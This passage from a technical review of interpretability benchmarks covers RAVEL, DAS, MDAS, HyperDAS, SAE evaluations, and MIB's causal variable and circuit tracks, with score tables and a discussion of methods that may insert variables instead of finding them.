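MDAS has the opposite advantage, because its training objective is almost the same as the benchmark's score, although the test entities or templates are new. Its score is therefore a useful estimate of how far a linear feature can separate the facts, but weaker evidence that MDAS would beat the other methods on a different measure of separation.

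The averages also don't show which inputs an edit works on. A Cause score of 57% could mean that the edit works slightly more than half the time on every city, or always on some cities and never on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate such cases by grouping inputs that can exchange values successfully. They trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a feature that seemed to carry the result in about 78% of tests. The grouping showed that the feature carried only C, which equals the result whenever "A and B" is false. They applied the same procedure to RAVEL's facts about cities.

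### When the model itself mixes the facts

A low score can also reflect how the model stores its knowledge. Huang and colleagues found two pairs of city attributes, country with language and latitude with longitude, that no supervised method could separate well. The five supervised methods have different objectives, so their shared failure suggests that the model itself entangles these facts. MDAS could separate language from continent.

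Some of the overlap comes from the form of the answers. The DAS feature for continent also changed the timezone 62% of the time, and timezone names such as "Asia/Shanghai" include the continent.

In other cases, the right answer is unclear. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, the model might reasonably give its continent as Asia. RAVEL counts that as a failure of isolation, because only the country was supposed to change. A perfect score may therefore be impossible if the model derives the continent from the country.

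MDAS couldn't separate past tense from a verb's other attributes, and it mostly learned to do nothing. On unseen verbs, the DAS feature for past tense changed the past tense 92% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 12% of the time. This would be expected if the feature held the verb's identity, since replacing "talk" with "win" changes every form of the word. The MDAS feature left the other attributes intact 88% of the time but changed the past tense only 1% of the time, and its Disentangle score for past tense was lower than that of DAS.

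The results also depend on the layer. For the MDAS country feature, Iso rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. Features from the first few layers did not work on unseen cities.

### Four public SAEs against single neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger gave SAEs a better chance in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). They tested four SAEs that other teams had trained and published, and chose the features with DBM, which learns from the effects of the edits. They compared these SAEs with the model's neurons, also chosen with DBM, and used DAS as an upper reference point.

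GPT-2 small does poorly on geography, so only 40 cities with one-token names passed the filter, even with five examples in the prompt. Chaudhary and Geiger formed all 1,600 pairs of these cities and split the pairs at random, so every city could appear in both training and test. The table gives the Disentangle scores first for changing the country while keeping the continent, then for the reverse.

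| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 52 to 59 | 39 to 44 |

The high DAS scores show that the model stores the two facts in separable subspaces. An SAE whose features covered those subspaces could have scored as high, but only OpenAI's TopK SAE did as well as the neurons.

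Even that may be easy to achieve. At layer 1, DBM copied 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to copying everything in the first case and nothing in the second. The country answer was right at least 96% of the time in both tests, but the continent answer was right only 46% to 48% of the time. Copying everything or nothing would produce these results if about half of the pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with 49% to 51% for the continent, so it may have barely separated the two facts.

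The SAEs do poorly partly because they reconstruct the hidden vector imperfectly. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the hidden vector at layer 1 with each SAE's reconstruction and made no other edit. GPT-2 kept about 95% of its knowledge of the cities with the OpenAI SAE, about half with the Bloom SAE, and almost none with one of the Apollo SAEs.

The study covers two attributes in one small, old model, and newer SAEs may do better. SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL to test them. Chanin found that this version's Disentangle score varies by only 0.2% between repeated runs on the same SAE.

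### Letting a network choose where to edit

MDAS edits a token that the researcher has picked in advance. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to make that choice from a written description, such as "the country of a city". The network works in four steps:

1. It reads the description, along with the model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts.
2. It scores every pair of tokens from the two prompts and picks the pairs to exchange, such as the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris".
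3. It adapts a fixed subspace, with 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, to the description.
4. It copies that part of the source token's hidden vector into the base token's.

For the third step, the network computes a vector $v$ from the description and reflects the fixed subspace $R'$:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\right)$$

A reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other, so the result is still a valid subspace for DAS.

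The table gives Disentangle scores on Llama3-8B, with a separate network for each entity type. The "symmetric" version comes from an extra experiment in which training encourages the network to treat the base and source prompts alike.

| | Cities | Laureates | Occupations | Objects | Verbs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 66.9 | 74.8 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 82.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
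| HyperDAS, symmetric | 83.9 | 73.8 | 68.1 | 96.2 | 62.6 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS improves on MDAS most for verbs and cities, but it needs about 2.4 times as much computation. A single network for all five entity types averages 80.7. The test prompts are new, but the entities also occur in the training data, so these results don't measure how well the method works on unseen cities.

### Does the method find the fact or insert it?

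Sun and colleagues worry that a method this flexible may insert information into the model instead of finding what is already there. Their own network had access to the attribute named in the prompt, and it learned to make no edit when that attribute differed from the one in the description, such as when the prompt asked for a country and the description asked for a latitude. This produced an excellent Iso score even though the network had not separated the attributes. They fixed the problem by hiding the mention of the attribute and all tokens after it.

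A second problem arose because HyperDAS can blend several tokens during training instead of choosing one. Three versions scored about 94% on occupations with blending allowed, but two of them failed once Sun and colleagues forced them to exchange tokens one for one. One of those two had copied the source's information into most of the base prompt, and the other had mixed all the hidden vectors together.

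The symmetric version tests the expectation that if a token stores a fact, an edit should read the fact from that token and write it to the same place. In three-token city names, the standard version usually reads from the last token and writes to the second-last. Symmetry doesn't lower the score on cities, so the improvement there doesn't depend on reading from one token and writing to another. On verbs, symmetry lowers the score from 96.0 to 62.6, below MDAS, so the original verb result is weaker evidence of where the model stores verb forms.

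Ordinary DAS can have a similar problem. For example, a model might represent Paris as (0, 0) and Tokyo as (1, 0), with its answer depending only on the second entry. Replacing Paris's whole vector with Tokyo's doesn't change the answer, because the second entry is 0 for both cities. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0.5, 0.5). Neither city produces a second entry of 0.5, and the answer may change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as an interpretability illusion. The learned direction combines a part that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the answer, and a dormant part that can affect the answer but doesn't normally vary.

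Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole vector. In one example, which uses RAVEL's questions about the language of a city, they edited the last hidden vector before Llama-3.2-3B's output. Copying the whole vector there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt, but DAS with its usual loss exceeded that effect on all 100 test pairs. Across their tasks, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole vector instead of making the new answer as likely as possible.

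RAVEL can hide this excess because it measures only which answer the model gives, not how strongly the model prefers it. If both edits produce "Asia", both receive full credit. In other cases, the excess may raise the Cause score by making the model switch to the new answer. Iso only partly guards against this, since an inserted signal for Asia can leave French unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned result alongside the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place.

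Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on how a method may transform hidden vectors, any algorithm can match any network. In its experiments, such matches were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and they carried over to unseen test data. DAS and MDAS allow only linear subspaces, which rules out the most extreme cases. But even if editing a subspace works reliably on unseen cities, the model may not use that subspace without the edit.

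## Can they find the variables a model computes with?

Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper gets 12 from the last digits, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. If a language model adds the same way, part of one of its hidden vectors should hold that carried 1, and setting it to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether methods can find such intermediate values. DAS, which learns its features from the effects of its own edits, did best in nearly every comparison. SAE features did somewhat worse than the model's own neurons.

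### Tasks, models and splits

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers locate the components of a model that carry out a task. In the causal variable track, they locate the features of a hidden vector that hold one value, such as the carry when adding two numbers. The tracks share four tasks, and the causal variable track adds RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities.

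| Task | Training | Validation | Public / private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 / 50 |
| ARC, easy questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
| ARC, hard questions | 1,119 | 299 | 586 / 586 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |

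In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a kite to" with the right name, in this case "Ann". The arithmetic questions use numbers of one or two digits. The multiple-choice questions are about the colour of an object, and each question states the colour, so the model needs no outside knowledge. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

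Mueller and colleagues chose multiple choice and ARC because there was little research on them. They believe theirs is the first causal study of how language models answer ARC questions.

The researchers concentrated on pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, because a variable is worth looking for only in a model that can do the task. They also dropped any example that the model got wrong before the edit. Llama-3.1 8B answers 95% of the additions and 92% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets every multiple-choice question right but only 30% of the additions. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the indirect object sentences correctly and scores less than 10% on everything else.

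Users fit a method on the training set, tune it on the validation set and test it on the public test set. For the private test, they upload their features to a website, where the organisers' program evaluates them. The private sentences for indirect object identification use new names and objects, so a method can't succeed on them by memorising how the model represents a name such as "Ann".

### How the causal variable track works

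Each test starts from a guess about the model's method, written as a small algorithm. For addition, the algorithm adds the last digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the result is 10 or more, and then adds the carry to the first digits. A method has to say which features of which hidden vector hold the carry. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the base question, 17 + 25, but give the carry the value it has in a second question, 30 + 47. No carry arises there, so the algorithm now returns 32.
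2. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and record the values of the proposed features.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, replace those features with the recorded values, and let it answer.
4. Count a success if the model also returns 32.

The second question is called the counterfactual. This example is demanding because the expected answer, 32, is not the right answer to either question. A method that changes nothing gets 42, and one that copies all the model's information about the counterfactual gets 77. A counterfactual such as 18 + 26 would be much easier because it also has a carry of 1, so the answer should stay at 42. Mueller and colleagues fixed the pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same mix.

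The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the edited model and the edited algorithm agree. If $D$ is the set of pairs of a base $b$ and a counterfactual $c$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[A_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = M_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

Here $A_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ when the variable $X$ takes its value from $c$, and $M_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's answer to $b$ when the features $\Pi$ take their values from $c$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

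The multiple-choice algorithm computes two variables, first the position of the right answer and then the letter at that position. Counterfactuals can distinguish the two by moving the right answer, changing the letters, or both. Suppose the base question lists brown, the right answer, last as D, and the counterfactual lists it first as Q. Copying the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer A, the first letter in the base question, while copying the letter should make it answer Q.

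One formula covers all the competing methods. If $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the hidden vectors from the two questions, the edit is

$$\tilde{h} = F^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot F(h_b) + m\odot F(h_c)\big)$$

$F$ rewrites a hidden vector as a list of features, and $F^{-1}$ turns the list back into a hidden vector. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each feature that supposedly holds the variable and a 0 for the rest. The methods differ as follows:

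- **Full vector:** $F$ changes nothing and the mask is all 1s, so the edit copies the whole hidden vector.
- **Neurons:** $F$ changes nothing, and the method learns the mask. This is DBM, as in RAVEL.
- **Principal components:** $F$ gives the vector's score along each principal component, and the method learns the mask.
- **SAE:** the encoder and decoder of a public SAE serve as $F$ and $F^{-1}$, and the method learns the mask. The SAEs come from GemmaScope and from LlamaScope, a similar collection for Llama.
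- **DAS:** the method learns $F$ itself, as a set of directions at right angles to each other.

This setup tests SAEs more fairly than RAVEL or AxBench did, because it trains the masks for neurons, principal components and SAE features on the same data to raise the same score. Differences in the resulting scores therefore come mostly from the features.

A variable can also move from token to token. In the multiple-choice task, the letter of the right answer first appears beside that answer, and the model later moves it to the last token, where it produces its reply. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few likely tokens and kept the one with the best score.

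### Results

The table below gives the baseline scores from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (November 2025), which revise many of those in the first version of the MIB paper. Scores are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Continent, Gemma-2 | Continent, Llama-3.1 |
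|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) | 75 (83) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) | 62 (74) |
| SAE | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 64 (72) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) | 53 (62) |

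DAS has the highest average in every column except the carry in Gemma-2. Including variables left out of the table, it beats neurons in 13 of 14 comparisons. Its lead over neurons is no smaller on the unfamiliar tasks, at 11 to 14 points on answer position compared with at most 7 on the carry. In the first version of the paper, DAS also found the answer position in the easy ARC science questions, averaging 76% in Gemma-2 and 74% in Llama-3.1. These scores are close to those on the colour questions, although the science questions are much more varied. So there is little sign that DAS does well only on tasks its designers knew.

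Some of the scores are less impressive when compared with trivial baselines. For answer position, a counterfactual that changes only the letters leaves the position the same, so the correct output is the model's original answer. An edit with no effect therefore scores about 33% if the three kinds of counterfactual count equally, and the SAE's 51% in Gemma-2 is not far above that. For the continent in Gemma-2, Muratore and Mathis's random subspace reached 61%. Neurons, principal components and SAE features scored within 5 points of that, and only DAS was clearly better.

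The carry is hard for every method to find. In Gemma-2, all five average between 29% and 33%, so the methods hardly differ from copying the whole vector. One possible reason is that Gemma-2 reads and writes numbers digit by digit, so a carry may not be stored at a single token where the researchers looked. The model may also add without a carry. Mueller and colleagues point out that a model may not use the same concepts as a person doing the same task. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm, and the benchmark provides no way to determine which. Llama-3.1 does have something like a carry, since DAS succeeds on 65% of the pairs at its best layer, compared with only 45% for the full vector.

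Indirect object identification, the task that the field knows best, is measured by the squared error between the score that the algorithm predicts for an answer and the score that the model gives it, unlike the other tasks. The baselines cover only GPT-2 Small and the attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The two variables are the position of the giver's name in the sentence and the name itself. Their respective errors are 1.93 and 2.19 for DAS, 2.00 and 2.18 for principal components, 2.05 and 2.23 for neurons, and 2.26 and 2.67 for the full vector. The learned methods have very similar errors.

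### Are SAE features no better than neurons?

Mueller and colleagues conclude in their abstract that SAE features are not better than neurons. The revised scores, averaged over layers, support a slightly stronger claim. Neurons score higher than SAE features in all 12 combinations of variable and model for which both methods have a score, by 1 to 12 points and by about 5 on average.

The scores are closer at the best layer, where the SAE leads in three cases, all in Gemma-2: continent (72 to 71), language (59 to 58) and the carry (44 to 43). One-point leads don't mean much. On the project's website, Mueller and colleagues name one exception to their conclusion, the continent in Gemma-2. This fits the first version of the paper, in which the SAE averaged 64 and neurons 63 for continent in Gemma-2, and both averaged 64 in Llama-3.1. In the revised scores, neurons average 66 in Gemma-2 and 68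 in Llama-3.1, while the SAE still averages 64 in both.

The revisions are a reason to be cautious about small differences between scores. The average score for principal components on the answer letter in Qwen-2.5 fell from 42 to 22, while their best-layer score on the same variable in Llama-3.1 rose from 60 to 99. The largest changes are in multiple choice, which has only 50 test questions. If the true accuracy is 77%, the accuracy measured on 50 independent questions has a standard error of about 6 points. Taking the best of a few dozen layers also favours lucky results.

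SAE features beat principal components in most of the revised averages, so the dictionary has some value for describing a hidden vector. But the advantage is not reliable. In the first version, principal components beat SAE features by 8 to 17 points on the easy ARC questions, for both variables in both models.

Limited training data may partly explain why the SAE scores lower than neurons. An SAE has many more features than a hidden vector has entries, so its mask has more numbers to learn. Neurons lead by 1 to 4 points on RAVEL, which has 100,000 training examples, and by 6 to 12 points on multiple choice, which has 110. The carry in Llama-3.1 doesn't fit this explanation well, because neurons lead by 9 points there even with more than 34,000 examples.

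Imperfect reconstruction is probably also part of the reason. If an SAE reproduced hidden vectors perfectly, a mask selecting all of its features would have the same effect as copying the full vector. The SAE would then score at least as high at its best layer as the full vector does at its own, as long as training found a mask at least as good as that one. Yet on answer position in Gemma-2, the SAE reaches 65% at its best layer and the full vector 77%. Either the SAE loses information the model needs, as Chaudhary and Geiger saw in GPT-2, or training settled on a poor mask.

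Neurons can score well without being individually understandable, because the mask can select hundreds of them and nobody has to be able to describe any one. The result shows only that, on these tasks, breaking hidden vectors into SAE features didn't make it easier to isolate a variable, even with labelled data to choose the features. DAS directions did make it easier, but finding them requires someone to specify the variable beforehand.

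### Why copying everything can score 100

Copying the full vector scores 100% at its best layer for the answer letter in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, matching or beating DAS. This is almost mathematically guaranteed, because by the last layers the last token's hidden vector determines the model's next word. If the model was about to answer Q to the counterfactual, copying that vector makes it answer Q to the base question too, which is what the algorithm predicts when the letter is the variable. The score shows that the answer has reached the last token by that layer, but not that the letter has been separated from the other information in the vector.

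The same edit fails for answer position. In the earlier example, copying the vector at a late layer gives Q when the right result is A. Copying the full vector at the best layer still scores 77% in Gemma-2, probably because the model has computed the position by that layer but hasn't yet retrieved the letter. Mueller and colleagues therefore read the multiple-choice results as strong evidence for the two-step algorithm.

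For this reason, the average over layers is usually more informative than the best layer. On the answer letter in Gemma-2, DAS averages 95% and copying the full vector averages 61%. Mueller and colleagues say the full vector's average is low because it carries both variables. At some layers, the copied position presumably interferes with the copied letter, and DAS avoids this by copying only the part that holds the letter. Some of the 34-point gap may also come from the strength of the edit, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole vector.

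### Non-linear features

DAS can describe a variable only as a flat subspace, a set of directions. If the model stores a variable on a curve, or the value depends on how two directions combine, DAS will find only part of it. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB, tested whether more flexible methods do better. Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS.

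Their non-linear version adds a small neural network to the training of the features:

$$u = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d\,u)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The network can learn to blend features in ways that no rotation can. The simpler version, which the team calls orthogonal, omits the first layer and applies only the tanh. The table shows the published results.

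| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
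| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains on RAVEL average 8 to 12 points, well above the uncertainty of about 1.4 points from 1,000 test examples. On multiple choice, the gains are at most 4 points on a test set of 50, and there is no gain on the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* overstates the results in describing the improvement as holding across tasks and models, given the carry result and the lack of any entry for Gemma-2.

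The extra flexibility may not have produced the gains. The orthogonal version is much less flexible than the non-linear one and does just as well on all three RAVEL attributes. The organisers also credit low-dimensional projections, so a smaller subspace may have helped by copying fewer unrelated facts about the city. Running ordinary DAS with the same number of dimensions could test this.

### When a map can match anything

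Flexible methods bring a danger that the organisers raise themselves. A method with enough freedom can compute the variable on its own, and the test will then credit the model with it. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes this worry precise. If nothing limits the map $F$ except that it must be reversible, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the two agree on every swap that the test can produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

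- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs give the same hidden vector at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

These are all plausible for a language model. The paper proves that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

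Such a match can arise roughly as follows. Suppose a network has memorised the answer to every addition and never computes a carry. Because 17 + 25 has its own hidden vector, a flexible enough map can identify the question from the vector and encode "carry = 1" in a coordinate reserved for the carry. The experimenter changes the 1 to a 0. The reverse map then has to turn the altered coordinates back into a hidden vector, and it can produce one that makes the network answer 32, because the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The network passes the test although the carry exists only in the map. DAS can't do this, because a rotation can't act as a lookup table or tailor the replacement vector to each question.

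The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one from limited data could still be impossible. The researchers therefore trained such maps, using reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. They first tested a small network that computes whether two comparisons, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, have the same outcome. Linear maps, as in DAS, found the separate comparisons well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate at all layers, so the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons disappeared. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

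The maps didn't match every proposed algorithm, though. For one that copies the first input and then works out the answer from there, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, so training fell short of what the theorem allows. Additional experiments suggested that the trained maps' limited capacity was the cause.

For language models, the paper uses Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout their training, and a task called indirect object identification. If Ann and Tom are in the park and Tom gives the kite, the answer is Ann, and if Ann gives it, the answer is Tom. The proposed variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but those with 31 and 70 million don't. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. They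 also matched the fully trained small models, which can't do the task, though less accurately. A model that gives wrong answers isn't carrying out the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

For the model with 410 million parameters, which starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly together with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every step, including the start. Linear maps still sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. Earlier studies had also found linear methods scoring above chance on random networks, so restricting the map reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

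### What controls this requires

The dispute resembles an older one about flexible probes, which researchers tried to settle by using control tasks with random labels and by plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes that debate as unsolved. It recommends using linear maps where there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. The evidence for a variable is stronger if a one-layer map can find it than if it takes eight layers.

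A second control would be to run Hirlimann and colleagues' methods on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights, using the same training data and settings. The copy can't answer the questions, so any success in reproducing the algorithm would come from the map. If the methods scored near chance on the copy, their 84% score on continents would be much more convincing.

The worry may apply less to these two methods than to the maps in the theorem. The shared task's organisers say the non-linear version uses its extra network only during training. If the resulting features are a linear subspace like those of DAS, the edit at test time is no more flexible than an ordinary DAS edit, and the non-linear step is just a different way to search for the subspace. The organisers still want more evidence that the features belong to the model and not only to the method.

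The control that MIB can best provide is new test material. In most of the Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but their names also occurred in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low accuracy on the new names. It had apparently learned to recognise particular people, as one would expect from the lookup argument. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this.

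MIB's private sentences for indirect object identification have the same property, since all their names are new. Hirlimann and colleagues submitted nothing for that task, so the shared task compared non-linear features with DAS only on tasks whose test data isn't guaranteed to have it. RAVEL's original split by entity could serve the same purpose for facts about cities. For example, a method could train on Paris and Tokyo and then have to change the model's answer about which continent Lima is on.

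MIB averages a method's score over layers, which rewards finding a variable at as many layers as possible. This is reasonable when the variable is present at every layer, at one token or another, as the answer letter may be. But a carry can't exist before the model has combined the last digits, so a correct method ought to fail at earlier layers. In the experiments on comparisons, only the non-linear maps succeeded everywhere. Under MIB's average they would have beaten the linear maps, whose failures may have reflected a real property of the network. A plot of accuracy by layer, next to the same plot for random weights, would show whether a method gets a higher average by finding the variable better or by appearing to find it at layers where it is absent.

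## Can they find the components that carry out a task?

Even when we know where Llama-3.1 holds a carried 1, we still need to find which parts of the model compute it and which parts use it. MIB's circuit track tests methods for finding all the parts behind a task. In the original comparison, gradient-based methods that need little compute did best, and sometimes beat the exact measurement they approximate. In 2026, a learned method beat them by a wide margin on one of the track's two measures, but much of that margin comes from a weakness in the measure.

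### The model as a graph

Every attention head and MLP reads the residual stream, so its input is a sum of what earlier components have written there. MIB treats the components as nodes. An edge is the part of one component's input that comes from one earlier component. A method gives every edge a score for its importance to the task, and the test then has four steps:

1. Keep the 0.1% of edges with the highest scores. They form the circuit.
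2. Run the model on a prompt, but replace what all other edges carry with what they carry on a counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer.
4. Repeat with larger circuits, up to 50% and then 100% of the edges.

For "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a kite to", the counterfactual replaces the second "Tom" with "Bob". Nothing in the new sentence favors Ann over Tom, so any preference for Ann must come from the circuit.

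Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer. If $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores the right answer, "Ann", 4 points above "Tom", and replacing every edge reduces this gap to 0. A circuit with a gap of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with a gap of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.5, which can happen when it leaves out components that reduce the gap.

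Mueller and colleagues build two measures on this ratio. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. MIB estimates both from ten circuit sizes. The table does it with only three:

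| Circuits | f at 0% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overshoot | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Useless until complete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For the circuits that overshoot, CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.95. CMD is the same sum calculated with the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.4 and 0, and it equals 0.45. Overshooting therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

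The two metrics differ by design, with CPR meant for finding the components that help the model with a task and CMD for explaining all of the model's behavior, including what hurts its performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

### How the methods score an edge

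**Exact activation patching** replaces one edge's signal with its counterfactual value, runs the rest of the model, and records how much $m$ changes. It needs a separate run for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues could use it only on the smaller models.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all these changes at once from a gradient. If $a_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt, $a'_u$ its output on the counterfactual, and $a_v$ the input of a later component $v$, the estimate is

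$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

EAP assumes that $m$ changes in a straight line as the signal changes. Suppose a signal is 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and $m$ rises one for one with the signal until the signal reaches 5, then stays flat. Replacing the original signal with the counterfactual one lowers $m$ by 5, but the slope at 10 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

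**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five points at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 10 × 0.4 = 4. One version, EAP-IG-activations, uses intermediate points separately at each layer. Another, EAP-IG-inputs, needs less compute because it uses them only at the model's input, and the network computes the rest.

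**Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)** learns a mask with one number per edge. Training rewards masks that preserve the model's output and penalises those that keep many edges. Unlike the patching methods, it tests many edges together.

**Information flow routes (IFR)** use no counterfactual. An edge counts as important if the earlier component's output closely resembles the later component's input.

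As a control, Mueller and colleagues also give every edge a random score.

### Results

The table shows scores on the public test sets. All methods except IFR and the random control use counterfactual prompts to find their circuits. "Object" stands for indirect object identification and "choice" for the multiple-choice colour questions.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2, object | CMD: Qwen-2.5, object | CMD: Llama-3.1, choice | CPR: GPT-2, object | CPR: Qwen-2.5, object | CPR: Llama-3.1, choice |
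|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Node-level EAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.87 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
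| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

EAP-IG-inputs does best on average on both measures. On Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.02, compared with 0.72 for random circuits, so its circuits come close to the full model with only a few percent of the edges. Several other methods do about as well on CMD for some tasks.

Methods that select whole nodes do badly on CMD because of how MIB counts circuit size. Each node counts as all its outgoing edges, even if the task needs only one of them. A single attention head would exceed the smallest sizes allowed, so Mueller and colleagues had to run the node-level methods on individual entries of each component's output. On the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, though, the node-level circuits have the highest CPR of the methods compared and a poor CMD, so they probably exceed the full model's performance.

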